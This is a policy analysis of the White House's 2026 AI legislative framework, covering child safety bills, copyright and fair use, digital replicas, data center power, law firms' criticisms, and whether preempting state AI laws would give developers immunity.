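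The Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA unanimously on 5 August, in a package that would also require AI companies to offer "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's use of chatbots. Birnbaum (2026), in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, identified the duty to "exercise reasonable care" as the main disagreement with the House. In September, some senators moved further from the White House's caution. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies themselves, in a draft that would also override state AI laws.

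By mid-November, senators were hoping to pass a different child safety bill as part of the annual defense policy bill, as Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*. The bill, written by Hawley and Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, would let victims of abuse sue platforms that promoted or facilitated the abuse "intentionally, knowingly or recklessly". A merely careless platform would not be liable, though it could breach a duty of care. If the White House wanted some liability but not too much, it could have recommended such a limit in March, and members would have known what to change in KOSA.

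### Copyright: leaving the question to the courts

Copyright lets authors control the copying of their work, and AI developers copy large numbers of books, articles and images to train their models. The developers' main defense is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. Congress wrote these factors into law in 1976 and can change them.

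Courts had begun to apply the test to AI before the White House published its recommendations. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could train its models on books it had lawfully acquired, but did not excuse the company's collection of pirated copies. Two days later another judge in the same court ruled for Meta, but warned that training on copyrighted work without permission would often be illegal.

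The White House thought training was lawful but acknowledged arguments to the contrary, so it wanted the courts to decide and Congress to stay out. Reason saw in this "a remarkable degree of deference" to judges, and Crossan and colleagues called the approach "deliberately incremental". But asking Congress to stay out goes further than deference, because it is a position against legislating. Congress could decide whether the current statute is fair to authors and AI developers, and change it, without interfering with the courts' work of interpreting it.

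Leaving the copyright question to the courts rules out bills that favor either side. Under the framework, Congress would not declare training lawful, even though the administration thinks it is. Nor would it pass a bill such as the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in July 2025 to let people sue companies that train AI on their copyrighted work without consent. But waiting favors developers, who can go on training without paying until a court rules against them, while authors have to finance lawsuits that may take years.

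Legislation could strengthen or weaken authors' bargaining power. Suppose a developer expects to pay $1,000 per book if it loses in court and puts the chance of losing at 30%. Leaving aside legal fees, it would pay up to $300 per book for a license that removed the risk. If Congress required licenses, authors could ask for more, because the developer would lose its chance of using their books for free. If Congress declared training to be fair use, the developer would have no reason to pay for a license.

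The White House wanted any law on collective bargaining by rights holders to leave open "when or whether such licensing is required". Under such a law, authors could share lawyers and refuse low offers together, but the price would still depend on the developer's chance of losing in court. If the courts ruled for developers, a collective would gain very little.

There is a reasonable case for waiting. Fair use depends heavily on the facts, and judges can examine how a particular company obtained its data and whether its model competes with the originals. A statute written in 2026 might suit the technology badly a few years later. The White House also asked Congress to monitor the courts and consider "additional protections for content creators" if gaps appear, which leaves room to change course. Opponents can reply that authors may lose much of their market before Congress acts.

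### The TRAIN Act

It is unclear whether the instruction to stay out extends to the TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, reintroduced in July 2025 with Blackburn and others. Authors often cannot tell whether a developer used their work, because companies rarely publish lists of their training data. Under the bill, a copyright holder who believed in good faith that a developer had used their work could ask a federal court clerk for a subpoena requiring the developer to hand over records showing what it copied. If the developer refused, courts would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise.

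The TRAIN Act concerns only how an author shows that copying took place. A court normally considers fair use after that, so the bill would not decide whether training is fair use. Read narrowly, the White House's advice leaves Congress free to pass the bill.

The advice is broader than that, because it covers "any actions that would impact" how judges resolve the question. Subpoenas would lead to more lawsuits and give judges better evidence about what developers copied, which could well influence rulings on fair use. A member who wanted to oppose the bill could reasonably quote this line. Still, nothing in the four pages concerns the disclosure of training data, which is the bill's whole purpose. Chilson is right that the President addressed the wider dispute between authors and AI companies, but wrong that the President told Congress what to do about this bill.

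### Digital replicas and the NO FAKES Act

Chilson has better evidence on digital replicas. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, sponsors the NO FAKES Act with seven Democratic and eight Republican co-sponsors. The bill would give each person an intellectual property right in their voice and visual likeness, according to Roll Call. It would bar people from distributing unauthorized replicas and companies from offering products designed mainly to make them. Platforms would have to remove unauthorized replicas, and those that made no good-faith effort to comply would face penalties of up to $750,000 per copy.

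The bill largely overlaps with the White House's suggestion, and its exemptions for parody, news and documentaries are close to the ones the White House wanted. A member of Congress could fairly conclude that the White House liked the general idea, although it asked lawmakers only to "consider" it.

But under the same recommendation, Congress should also stop people from abusing such a law "to stifle free speech online". Reason argued that the NO FAKES Act "would do just that by holding platforms liable" for hosting replicas. A platform risks a large penalty if it leaves up an illegal replica and much less if it removes a lawful parody, so it has a reason to remove anything that draws a complaint. NetChoice, a technology industry group, made a similar objection and added that the bill would not create the uniform national standard its sponsors had promised.

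The sponsors included a safeguard that lets people file a counter-notice if they think a platform has removed their work by mistake, though NetChoice called that system unworkable. Coons described the bill as a "real compromise", and TikTok and YouTube supported it. But when the Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote, four of its senators, three of them Republicans, raised concerns, mostly about free speech.

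Both sides of this dispute could quote the March text. The White House told members of Congress what to worry about, but did not say whether counter-notices were adequate protection or whether platforms should be liable at all. It was willing to include the NO FAKES Act in the June trade, which is clearer evidence of support for the bill than anything it wrote in March.

### Electricity for data centers

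Chilson does not mention the DATA Act, but it fits his argument fairly well. Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it in January 2026, before the White House published its recommendations. Troutman Energy Report's *Senate Proposes Bill to Exempt Isolated Large Loads from Federal Regulation* (2026) explains that the bill would create a category called the "consumer-regulated electric utility" for new power systems that serve new customers and have no connection to the main grid. These utilities would be exempt from most federal electricity regulation. Three House Republicans introduced a companion bill on 21 April, according to Must Read Alaska's *Begich Introduces Companion Bill to Meet Data Center Energy Demands* (2026).

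Senator Tom Cotton and the White House both wanted more power for AI without higher bills for households. Cotton's office said he wanted the United States to lead in AI without "Arkansans paying higher energy costs". A data center with its own isolated power plant needs no new transmission lines that other customers might have to pay for, but it could still compete with ordinary power stations for gas and turbines.

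The methods differ, however. The White House asked for faster federal permits, while Cotton's bill would remove regulation of the utility itself. The White House also wanted to encourage "behind-the-meter" generation, meaning power produced on the customer's side of the utility's meter. Customers who generate power this way often stay connected to the grid. A data center that ran on its own gas turbines but kept a grid connection as backup would fit the recommendation but fall outside the DATA Act. A supporter of the White House's plan could vote for Cotton's bill, but would still need another bill to carry out the recommendation on permits.

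The promise to protect households is compatible with even more approaches. *Trump AI directive could spur congressional action on data centers* (Davidson, 2026) described several bills already pending in March. Hawley and Blumenthal's GRID Act would require all new data centers to use their own power and existing ones to move off the grid within ten years. A House bill by Democrats Greg Landsman and Don Beyer would have federal energy regulators hold a conference and report on ways to protect customers. The GRID Act would impose a large cost on the industry and the House bill almost none, yet supporters of either could say they were following the White House.

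Kratsios was more precise on social media than the White House had been in its recommendations. He wrote that Congress "should codify" the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which technology companies promised to supply or pay for their own power. Hawley had also called for putting the pledge into law. But his co-sponsor, Blumenthal, called the White House proposal "pathetic and a non-starter" and said that Democrats would block it.

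The White House's view of one later bill was much clearer. Five days after it published the recommendations, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a nationwide pause on building and expanding AI data centers until Congress passed comprehensive safeguards, as Mintz's *White House Releases National AI Legislative Framework* reports. That pause contradicts the White House's request to "accelerate AI infrastructure buildout". Chilson's claim holds up best for bills like this, which would stop or heavily restrict the industry. On the bills he named, members who wanted to follow the President usually still had to ask the White House what it wanted.

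## Why lawyers and analysts called the framework aspirational and noncommittal

The two adjectives come from the headline of TechTarget's *U.S. federal AI framework deemed aspirational, noncommittal*, a news report that appeared the week after the release. Michael Leone, an analyst at Omdia, a research firm with the same owner as TechTarget, judged the framework "noncommittal." "Aspirational" appears only in the headline. The one lawyer quoted, Tyler Thompson of Reed Smith, uses neither word.

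Leone wrote on LinkedIn that someone seemed to have asked ChatGPT to "draft me an AI legislative framework that doesn't commit to anything". He considered preemption "real progress" because fifty separate state regimes would never work, but he criticized the rest of the framework. His two main examples were copyright, where the White House said that training AI models was lawful and then left the decision to the courts, and regulatory sandboxes, where it offered "a bullet point with no substance behind it".

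The framework's sandbox proposal supports the charge that it is noncommittal. To create a sandbox, Congress has to decide who may relax which rules, and for how long. Senator Ted Cruz's sandbox bill would give AI developers two-year waivers, renewable up to four times, according to Cooper and colleagues, so a company could avoid a rule for ten years. The White House asked only for sandboxes that "help unleash American ingenuity", so a senator who wanted ten-year waivers and one who wanted six-month trials could both claim to be following the President.

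Leone's copyright example is weaker, because the White House firmly told Congress to stay out of the question. In the Lawfare article *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, Jakub Kraus (2026) suspected that this was strategic, and that the White House expected the courts to treat AI developers better than any bill that could pass. If so, the White House deliberately left the decision to the courts, and Leone mistook that for indecision.

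Thompson was more positive than the headline. He saw chances for the parties to agree on child safety and data centers' energy use, though he expected preemption to be a serious obstacle. *Decoding the 2026 White House AI blueprint*, a summary by his firm, Reed Smith, described a preference for light regulation and did not call the framework aspirational either.

TechTarget also mistook the framework for an executive order and reported Thompson's estimate that 70% to 80% of it relied on Congress. In fact, all of the framework's recommendations do. Calling it an executive order may have made it look emptier than it was, because readers expect an executive order to instruct federal agencies.

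### What the law firms found missing

Law firms made a more detailed case in their alerts to clients. Companies mainly wanted to know what they had to do differently. Kilpatrick's *Big Headlines, Modest Impact* called the framework a "directional policy signal" and told companies' lawyers that they did not need to make immediate changes. That advice has little bearing on whether the framework was useful to Congress, but several firms also considered how lawmakers might turn the recommendations into a statute and found large gaps.

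Davis Wright Tremaine saw no sign that the White House would follow its list with bill text. The firm also noted that the White House had not defined "child", which might mean anyone under 18 or, as in the federal children's privacy law, anyone under 13. The White House used "minors", which usually means people under 18, in its requests for age checks and safety features, so the uncertainty matters most for its requests about parental controls and children's data.

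Cooper and colleagues, lawyers at Jenner & Block, observed that the White House told Congress what to achieve but said little about how. For example, it asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" without saying what the standard should be. This gap is more serious than a missing definition, because the standard would replace the state laws.

McGuireWoods found no penalties, compliance mechanisms or oversight structures in the framework. For example, the White House did not say which agency should investigate a company that ignored a law requiring AI services to check users' ages, how large a fine the agency could impose, or whether parents could sue. McGuireWoods still considered the framework "a serious, if incomplete, attempt" to bring order to AI law.

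In *Trump Administration Unveils Its AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), Goodwin expected critics to object that the proposals for workers were vague and unfunded. The firm called the whole framework "a statement of principles rather than a detailed legislative blueprint". It overstated the framework's gaps when it wrote that the White House had not addressed national security. In the framework's second section, the White House asks Congress to make sure that national security agencies can understand frontier models, and Goodwin's own summary mentions this request.

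The employment law firm Littler focused on discrimination. Colorado's AI Act, which had not yet taken effect in March, would require businesses that use AI for important decisions about hiring, lending or housing to assess the risks each year. Ray, Whitbread and colleagues, in *The Federal Administration Makes Legislative Recommendations for U.S. AI Policy*, noted that the White House neither exempted state laws against AI discrimination from preemption nor proposed a federal replacement. They warned that employers might have to justify decisions made by hiring software that they could not explain.

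The March framework did not address discrimination, and Ray and colleagues did not think this was an oversight. Trump had argued in the December 2025 executive order that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results, so the omission was consistent with the administration's earlier position.

Other omissions are harder to interpret. Kraus found nothing in the framework about export controls on computer chips, methods of identifying AI-generated content, or the federal government's own use of AI for surveillance and weapons. Cooper and colleagues found little about AI agents that act with limited human oversight. In a negotiation, a party that leaves out a subject might oppose any rule on it or be willing to accept one.

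Readers drew opposite conclusions from the framework about rules for frontier AI companies, and its text did not settle which was right. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supported the framework, noted that the White House had not asked for transparency, safety testing or protection for whistleblowers, and urged Congress to set national transparency rules soon. In Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House AI Framework* (2026), a podcast by the law firm Ballard Spahr, Bullock took the lack of federal rules as a sign of the influence of David Sacks, who he said wanted essentially no regulation of AI.

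### Conflicts the White House left unresolved

Davis Wright Tremaine also complained that the White House did not resolve, and sometimes did not acknowledge, the conflicts of interest its proposals would create. For example, the White House wanted companies to build data centers faster without raising household electricity bills. Suppose a utility spends $100 million on power lines for a new data center. If households pay none of it, then the data center, other businesses, the utility's shareholders or taxpayers must. The Ratepayer Protection Pledge suggests that the White House would have the technology companies pay. But state commissions usually set household electricity rates, so Congress might have to override them to guarantee that households don't pay, even though the White House also asked Congress to respect the states' authority.

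The plan to rely on existing regulators has a similar problem. Gregory Szewczyk, a partner at Ballard Spahr, thought it was sound because those agencies know their industries. But he warned that busy agencies might get the extra work without extra staff, and the White House did not ask Congress to give them any. Kilpatrick added that an AI system used in several industries could face a patchwork of standards, which was the White House's own complaint about state laws.

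The recommendations also conflicted with the administration's own conduct. The White House asked Congress to stop the government from coercing technology companies for "partisan or ideological" reasons. The Foundation for American Innovation found this somewhat ironic, because Anthropic and the Department of War were in court that week over what the foundation considered the most egregious recent case of such pressure. Cooper and colleagues noted that the White House had offered no objective baseline for ideological neutrality. It is therefore unclear whether the administration would accept a law strict enough to cover its own dispute with Anthropic.

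### Counting the recommendations

The table groups the White House's recommendations by what Congress would have to do, a classification made for this reference, instead of by subject as the White House did. It counts each of the 27 top-level recommendations once, according to its main request. Kraus's total of "a little over 30" probably includes the six sub-points in the preemption section.

| What the White House asked Congress to do | Number | Recommendations |
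|---|---|---|
| Put duties on companies | 5 | Parental controls; age checks; safety features for minors; children's privacy; protection of households from data centers' electricity costs |
| Refrain from legislating | 5 | No ambiguous content standards or open-ended liability; no action affecting fair use; no new AI regulator; no preemption of general child protection laws; no preemption of other listed state powers |
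| Spend money, build capacity or study a problem | 7 | Enforcement against scams; expertise in national security agencies; help for small businesses; federal datasets; AI training; research on jobs; land-grant institutions |
| "Consider" or "monitor" something | 3 | Collective licensing; digital replicas; copyright rulings |
| Something else | 7 | Preemption of state AI laws (two); limits on federal pressure over content (two); faster permits; regulatory sandboxes; building on earlier measures to protect children |

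Some of these choices are debatable, especially in the first row. The White House asked Congress to give parents "robust tools", and Davis Wright Tremaine wondered how Congress could do that without requiring companies to provide them. On children's privacy, Congress would only affirm that existing protections apply to AI. On electricity, it might regulate utilities instead of AI companies. Only the requests for age checks and safety features plainly call for new duties on AI companies, so a stricter count would cut the first row from five to two.

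The recommendations are worded more firmly than "noncommittal" implies. Only three of the 27 are merely for Congress to consider or monitor something. Five are for Congress to refrain from legislating, too few to support Bullock's description of the recommendations in the podcast as mostly negative. Adding the two on preemption and the two on federal pressure, which would restrain other parts of government, brings those five to only nine, a third of the list.

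Bullock's larger criticism was that the White House wanted very broad preemption and offered very little federal policy in return. The count supports him, since so few of the recommendations would put duties on companies. But it weights every recommendation equally, although overriding state AI laws would matter far more than helping land-grant universities.

Some of the recommendations are firmly worded but vague about what Congress should do. The White House said that Congress "should augment" law enforcement against AI-enabled scams. Davis Wright Tremaine took this to mean more funding and other resources, while Kraus thought it might mean a review by federal agencies or support for a bill expanding liability for AI-related fraud. In the first recommendation on the list, the White House asks Congress to "build on" the administration's work to protect children, including the Take It Down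 Act. Kraus could not find a concrete action in it.

Some of the instructions not to legislate are easier to apply. For example, anyone can check whether a bill creates a new federal body to write rules for AI. But Kraus called the warning against "open-ended liability" "fairly ambiguous and open-ended". Szewczyk found the preemption section more detailed than most of the others, although lawyers disagreed about what its categories covered. Davis Wright Tremaine described the gaps but concluded that "some points are clear", among them that the administration wanted to encourage AI development and opposed an overarching national system of regulation. Overall, the White House was more definite about the regulation it opposed than about the federal programs and protections it wanted.

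### How much detail a term sheet needs

Supporters replied to the lawyers that the details would come later. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics adopted Chilson's comparison in the podcast, saying that a term sheet leaves "room for negotiation". The Foundation for American Innovation called the framework "an anchor for negotiations". R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* called the framework a better starting point than Senator Marsha Blackburn's 291-page draft, so length was not necessarily an advantage. CSET, which had no stake in defending the framework, also described it as the "opening move in an ongoing negotiation".

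Comparing the framework to a term sheet is a good answer to the complaint about bill text, and probably to the one about the definition of "child", since a business term sheet leaves the exact wording for later. But a term sheet does set out the main terms, especially the price. The main terms of a national AI law would include what the national standard requires, who enforces it and how much Congress spends, and the White House left all of these open. Even the Foundation for American Innovation wrote that the framework was "still missing several essential elements for a viable national standard".

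The White House also invited a stricter test than the framework's supporters wanted to apply when its press release described the document as a "comprehensive national legislative framework" that addressed "the most pressing policy topics that AI presents". Critics took that description seriously when they looked for penalties, funding and protection against discrimination. Chilson's more modest description, "term sheet", fits the four pages better.

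Stout's version of the argument differs from Chilson's. Stout did not expect Congress to pass one large AI law, and thought members might add individual ideas to other bills as opportunities arose. That is a realistic account of how Congress works, but it makes the framework much less like a business deal, in which a party accepts some terms to get others. If members can choose the recommendations they like, the framework is closer to a list of suggestions.

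Bullock wanted a serious deal that traded some preemption for federal AI policy, but he doubted that the White House was offering one. He compared the framework's three widely spaced pages with the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which had 28 single-spaced pages and specific proposals on frontier AI, and concluded that the administration was not really trying to pass a law. The June trade that Stan reported counts against that conclusion, but much of what the administration offered then came from existing bills by members of Congress. Those bills contained the definitions and enforcement rules that the lawyers had found missing from the framework in March.

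ZwillGen agreed with the critics that the framework was brief and high-level and created no legal obligations, but thought its likely value lay in "framing and agenda signaling", which does not require bill text. The White House had turned its views on seven subjects into a request to Congress and gathered its scattered earlier statements into a list that agencies, companies and states could consult. Cooley's *White House Releases AI Regulatory Blueprint* (2026) similarly called the framework the "most concrete statement yet" of what the administration wanted from Congress, though the framework could still be too vague to turn directly into law.

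Early use of the framework supports ZwillGen's view. Within three weeks of the release, according to Kraus, the industry group NetChoice had quoted the warning about ambiguous standards and open-ended liability while opposing an AI bill in Tennessee. The White House had addressed that warning to Congress, and it had no legal force in any state. Its vagueness may have helped NetChoice, because a loosely worded principle applies to more bills, but it is a drawback in a negotiation, where the other side needs to know what would satisfy the White House.

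Both sides accept that the framework binds no one, and Chilson himself writes that the four pages "won't generate that law themselves". They disagree about whether the White House's positions were definite enough to bargain over. Some were, including its opposition to state regulation of AI development and to a new federal regulator. But the White House gave opponents very little to accept or reject on enforcement, funding and federal rules for AI developers, the subjects on which members of Congress most needed an offer if they were to give up their states' laws.

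## Whether overriding state AI laws would give companies immunity

How much authority the states would lose depends on the framework's seventh section, which is under 250 words long. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that it "would shield developers from lawsuits". Weissman of Public Citizen, in a statement quoted in Government Technology's *What the New Federal AI Framework Could Mean for States*, called it a framework "to protect Big Tech at the expense of everyday Americans". Chilson replied that critics who called it immunity were perhaps the most confused of all.

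Immunity means a company does not have to pay for harm it causes, even if it broke a legal duty, whereas preemption removes the duty under state law. But if Congress removes a state duty without adding a federal one, the result may be the same for an injured person. The dispute is therefore mainly about which state laws Congress would override and whether anything would replace them.

### The wording of the preemption section

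Besides its general request to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", the White House named three things states should not do and three powers they should keep. The table pairs each item with a state action it clearly covers and one that is harder to classify.

| Item in the framework | Clear case | Doubtful case |
|---|---|---|
| Development clause: states should not "regulate AI development" | A license that a company needs before it trains a large model | A duty to publish a safety plan for the model |
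| Lawful-use clause: states should not "unduly burden" the use of AI for otherwise lawful activity | A ban on writing advertisements with AI | A duty to tell customers that they are talking to a chatbot |
| Third-party clause: states should not "penalize AI developers" for a third party's unlawful conduct | An automatic fine on the developer whenever a user commits fraud with its model | A lawsuit claiming that the developer left out an obvious safeguard |
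| States keep "laws of general applicability" | The prosecution of a swindler who used AI to imitate a victim's grandson | A child safety law that covers only chatbots |
| States keep their zoning laws | A county's refusal to allow a data center beside a school | A statewide pause on new data centers |
| States keep control over their own use of AI | A rule against facial recognition by state police | A rule that state contractors must test every model they sell to anyone |

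The doubtful cases arise mostly because the White House did not define terms such as "undue." Judges already apply a similar idea under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Supreme Court asked whether a state law's burden on interstate commerce was clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. If Congress copied the White House's wording into a statute, courts might have to weigh state AI laws one by one, and companies could wait years to learn which ones they had to obey. The wording would therefore provide little of the certainty that supporters of preemption want.

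The exception for generally applicable laws is ambiguous too. It includes "particular laws to protect children, prevent fraud, and protect consumers". A state could argue that a statute on chatbots and children is one of these particular laws. A company could reply that the phrase only gives examples of general laws, and that a statute written for chatbots is not general. The White House's example in the section on children supports the company's reading, because it is a ban on child sexual abuse material that applies whether or not the material is AI-generated.

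The exception supports Chilson in one respect. It lets states enforce general laws "against AI developers and users", so the White House did not propose to exempt developers from all state law.

### The comparison with Section 230

Critics compared the proposal to Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. In 1995 a New York court had ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory message because it moderated its message boards. Congress responded with a rule that no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A person defamed by an anonymous review can therefore sue the reviewer, but usually not the website.

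Chilson considers the comparison to Section 230 "exactly backward". He says Congress passed that law as tort reform, limiting lawsuits that people could already bring for injuries, because a flood of cases threatened the early internet. He says the White House was concerned instead with state legislatures creating new duties for AI developers and new rights to sue them for harm that other people cause. He fears that such laws would draw enforcement away from wrongdoers and "toward deep pockets". Overriding them would leave general tort law in place.

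His history is doubtful, since Congress was reacting largely to the Prodigy ruling and few similar cases existed by 1996. The distinction between old and new law matters more, and it has some support in the text. The third-party clause falls under a request to preempt "state AI laws", and ordinary negligence law is not an AI law. But the clause is not limited to AI laws. The White House wrote that states should not penalize developers for a third party's unlawful conduct, and a state can penalize them through its courts, under old law, as well as through its legislature.

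The clause also resembles Section 230 in that it mainly relieves a company of responsibility for what its users do. It might matter more to AI developers than Section 230 does, because Section 230 covers information that somebody else provided, whereas a chatbot composes its own answers. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it does not protect generative AI. Developers therefore cannot count on it, and the third-party clause could give them some of the protection they lack.

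The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, a 2005 federal law, is a closer comparison than Section 230. It blocks most lawsuits against gun makers over a third party's "criminal or unlawful misuse" of their products, which is nearly the White House's wording. It allows suits over defective designs, except where someone deliberately fired the gun in committing a crime. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the act barred Mexico's suit against American gun makers. People commonly call the act's protection immunity, although gun makers can still be liable for other things. Whether the AI clause should also be called immunity would depend on the exceptions Congress wrote into it.

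### Consistency and the strictest state

Chilson says the purpose of preemption is consistency. A company trains a model in one state and offers it in all of them. If California, Colorado and North Carolina set different rules for developers, he argues, the company might follow the strictest rules everywhere, so a few legislatures would govern the whole country without a vote from anyone else.

This argument is strongest for rules about training. A developer cannot reasonably train a separate model for each state, so if one state banned a common training method, the model would change for people in every state. The argument is much weaker for rules about use, because a bank can send a notice to loan applicants in Colorado without sending one to applicants in Texas.

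Chilson also warns that no company could comply with fifty legal regimes at once. That does not fit well with his point about the strictest state. If a company can satisfy every state by obeying the strictest one, compliance is expensive but possible. It becomes impossible only when two states' rules contradict each other, and so far the state laws on frontier models mostly do not. According to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's October report for the center-right American Enterprise Institute, the California, New York and Illinois laws all center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey called mandatory transparency the right starting point.

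The complaint about democracy is stronger, but it applies to many state laws on products. In *National Pork Producers*, the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raise most of the pigs. Congress can override such a law if it dislikes the national effect.

A rule can also be consistent nationwide and still give companies immunity. Congress could require every AI developer to take reasonable care, or forbid every state from requiring it. Either rule would be the same in all fifty states, but only the first would give an injured person a claim. The White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and recommended no federal duties for the development of frontier models. The consistent national rule for developing those models would then be that developers had no duties under state or federal AI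 law.

### How much the Constitution lets Congress take

Chilson writes that the powers left to the states make the proposal "far more federalism-friendly than the Constitution requires". He is largely right. The Commerce Clause lets Congress regulate commerce "among the several States", and the Supremacy Clause makes valid federal laws prevail over state ones. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress ban even marijuana grown at home for personal medical use, because growing it could affect the national market. AI models sold across the country are an easier case. ZwillGen also thought Congress had the authority, especially if it legislated clearly under the Commerce Clause.

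The exception for zoning is a real concession by this measure, because Congress could probably limit local zoning of data centers. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 already stops towns from rejecting cell towers over the health effects of radio emissions that meet federal standards. The exception for a state's own use of AI is a smaller concession, because Congress has less freedom to tell state governments how to run their services.

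But the Constitution also restricts how Congress can preempt state law. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that prohibited states from legalizing sports betting, because Congress may not give orders to state legislatures. A valid preemption law must regulate private people or companies by giving them duties or rights. The Court's example was a 1978 law that stops states from regulating airline fares. In effect, it gives airlines a federal right to set their own prices.

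The White House wrote its three clauses as limits on what states may do. To be safe, Congress would have to turn them into rules for companies. If it imposed no federal duties, the natural way to do this would be to give developers a right to build models free of state regulation, which, for AI development, is close to what the critics mean by immunity.

Chilson's comparison also makes almost any AI bill look generous to the states, because the Constitution would let Congress take far more power from them than any president has proposed. Members of Congress are more likely to compare a bill with current law, under which the states already have all of these powers.

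### Product liability and foreseeable misuse

Davis Wright Tremaine made the most serious objection to Chilson's claim that general law would survive. It concerns product liability, the state law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries their defective products cause. In many states, a design is defective if the maker could have reduced a foreseeable danger by adopting a reasonable alternative. The same principles apply to ladders, cars and medicines, so product liability is generally applicable law and states would keep it.

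However, product liability also covers foreseeable misuse, including illegal misuse. The firm's example is a car whose brakes fail above the speed limit. Speeding is illegal, but everyone knows drivers do it. If such a car hit a pedestrian, the manufacturer could not defend itself by pointing out that the driver was speeding.

The two recommendations conflict when the product is an AI model. The exception for general laws would let a state hold the developer responsible for a dangerous design, but the third-party clause would stop the state from penalizing the developer if a user caused the harm by committing a crime. The same lawsuit would therefore be both allowed and prohibited. The firm asked whether the White House meant to protect developers that failed to include safeguards against the creation of child sexual abuse material, which is a federal crime. The White House did not say which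 recommendation should prevail.

A defender of the framework could try to reconcile the two by distinguishing the developer's fault from the user's. On this reading, the third-party clause prohibits only liability without fault, so a court could still order a developer to pay for its own bad design. But the clause would then change very little, because the law rarely makes a company pay for a stranger's crime unless the company itself did something wrong. If the clause prohibits more than that, it limits the general law that Chilson says would be safe.

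The word "penalize" might also leave companies open to lawsuits, since it could cover fines but not the compensation that an injured person wins in court. The Supreme Court has ruled both ways on similar questions. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a heart catheter burst. Federal law barred states from adding their own "requirements" for such devices, and the Court held that an award of damages would amount to one. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court let a man sue over the death of his wife, who had been struck by a boat propeller, although federal law preempted differing state boat safety rules. That statute referred to a state "law or regulation" and included a savings clause preserving ordinary lawsuits.

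A savings clause does not always preserve state lawsuits. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a suit over a missing airbag because it conflicted with a federal safety standard, even though the federal statute had a clause meant to preserve such suits. If Congress wants product liability claims to survive an AI law, it would be wise to say so explicitly and explain how the third-party clause affects those claims.

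### A design-defect suit

Courts have had little chance to settle how product liability applies to AI. Davis Wright Tremaine knew of no case in which a court had held an AI developer liable for a defective design. Its main example was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to the company's chatbots, died by suicide. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to proceed, but the parties later settled, so no court decided whether the design was defective.

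*Garcia* would probably survive the framework, because the claim rested on general state law and concerned the company's own chatbot. The third-party clause applies to unlawful conduct by somebody else, and the boy had done nothing unlawful. The case is good evidence that people will bring design-defect claims against AI companies, but the clause threatens other kinds of claims more.

A harder case would involve a user who commits a crime. Suppose an app uses AI to identify strangers from photographs and find their home addresses. A stalker uses it to find a woman and injures her, and she sues the developer for failing to withhold addresses. Her lawyer would argue that the developer could foresee stalking and prevent it cheaply. The developer would answer that the state was penalizing it for the stalker's crime. The outcome under the framework is unclear. This outcome matters most to the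 immunity dispute because many of the harms people fear from AI involve a user who breaks the law.

Some Democrats wanted to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. In October 2026 a House Democrat circulated a draft that would do so, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### California's law on frontier models

A federal law based on the framework would probably override California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first law of its kind in the country and a milder successor to SB 1047, which the state's governor vetoed in 2024.

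California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes by an unsupervised model, or a model that escapes control.

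Companies must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and they must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

California could argue that SB 53 is a disclosure law, since the state does not approve models or limit how dangerous they can be. But a company has to follow its own published plan, which must cover matters such as the security of unreleased models and the risks of using them internally. Those are rules about how a company develops AI, so the development clause fits. The exception for general laws would not apply, because SB 53 covers only AI developers. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that the bipartisan House draft of June would have barred state laws "targeting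 the development of AI models", which describes SB 53 even more plainly.

The third-party clause has little to do with SB 53, the best-known state law on frontier AI. SB 53 addresses the danger that criminals will misuse models, but it penalizes companies for their own failures to publish, report or keep their promises. Chilson's worry about laws that punish developers for other people's acts therefore does not apply to it.

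California could still use its general false advertising laws against a company that lied to customers about the safety of its models. SB 53 lets developers meet its incident reporting rules by following a federal standard that the state has designated as at least equally strict. Congress could therefore reduce duplicate reporting by writing a rule strict enough to qualify, without overriding California.

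### Colorado's law on automated decisions

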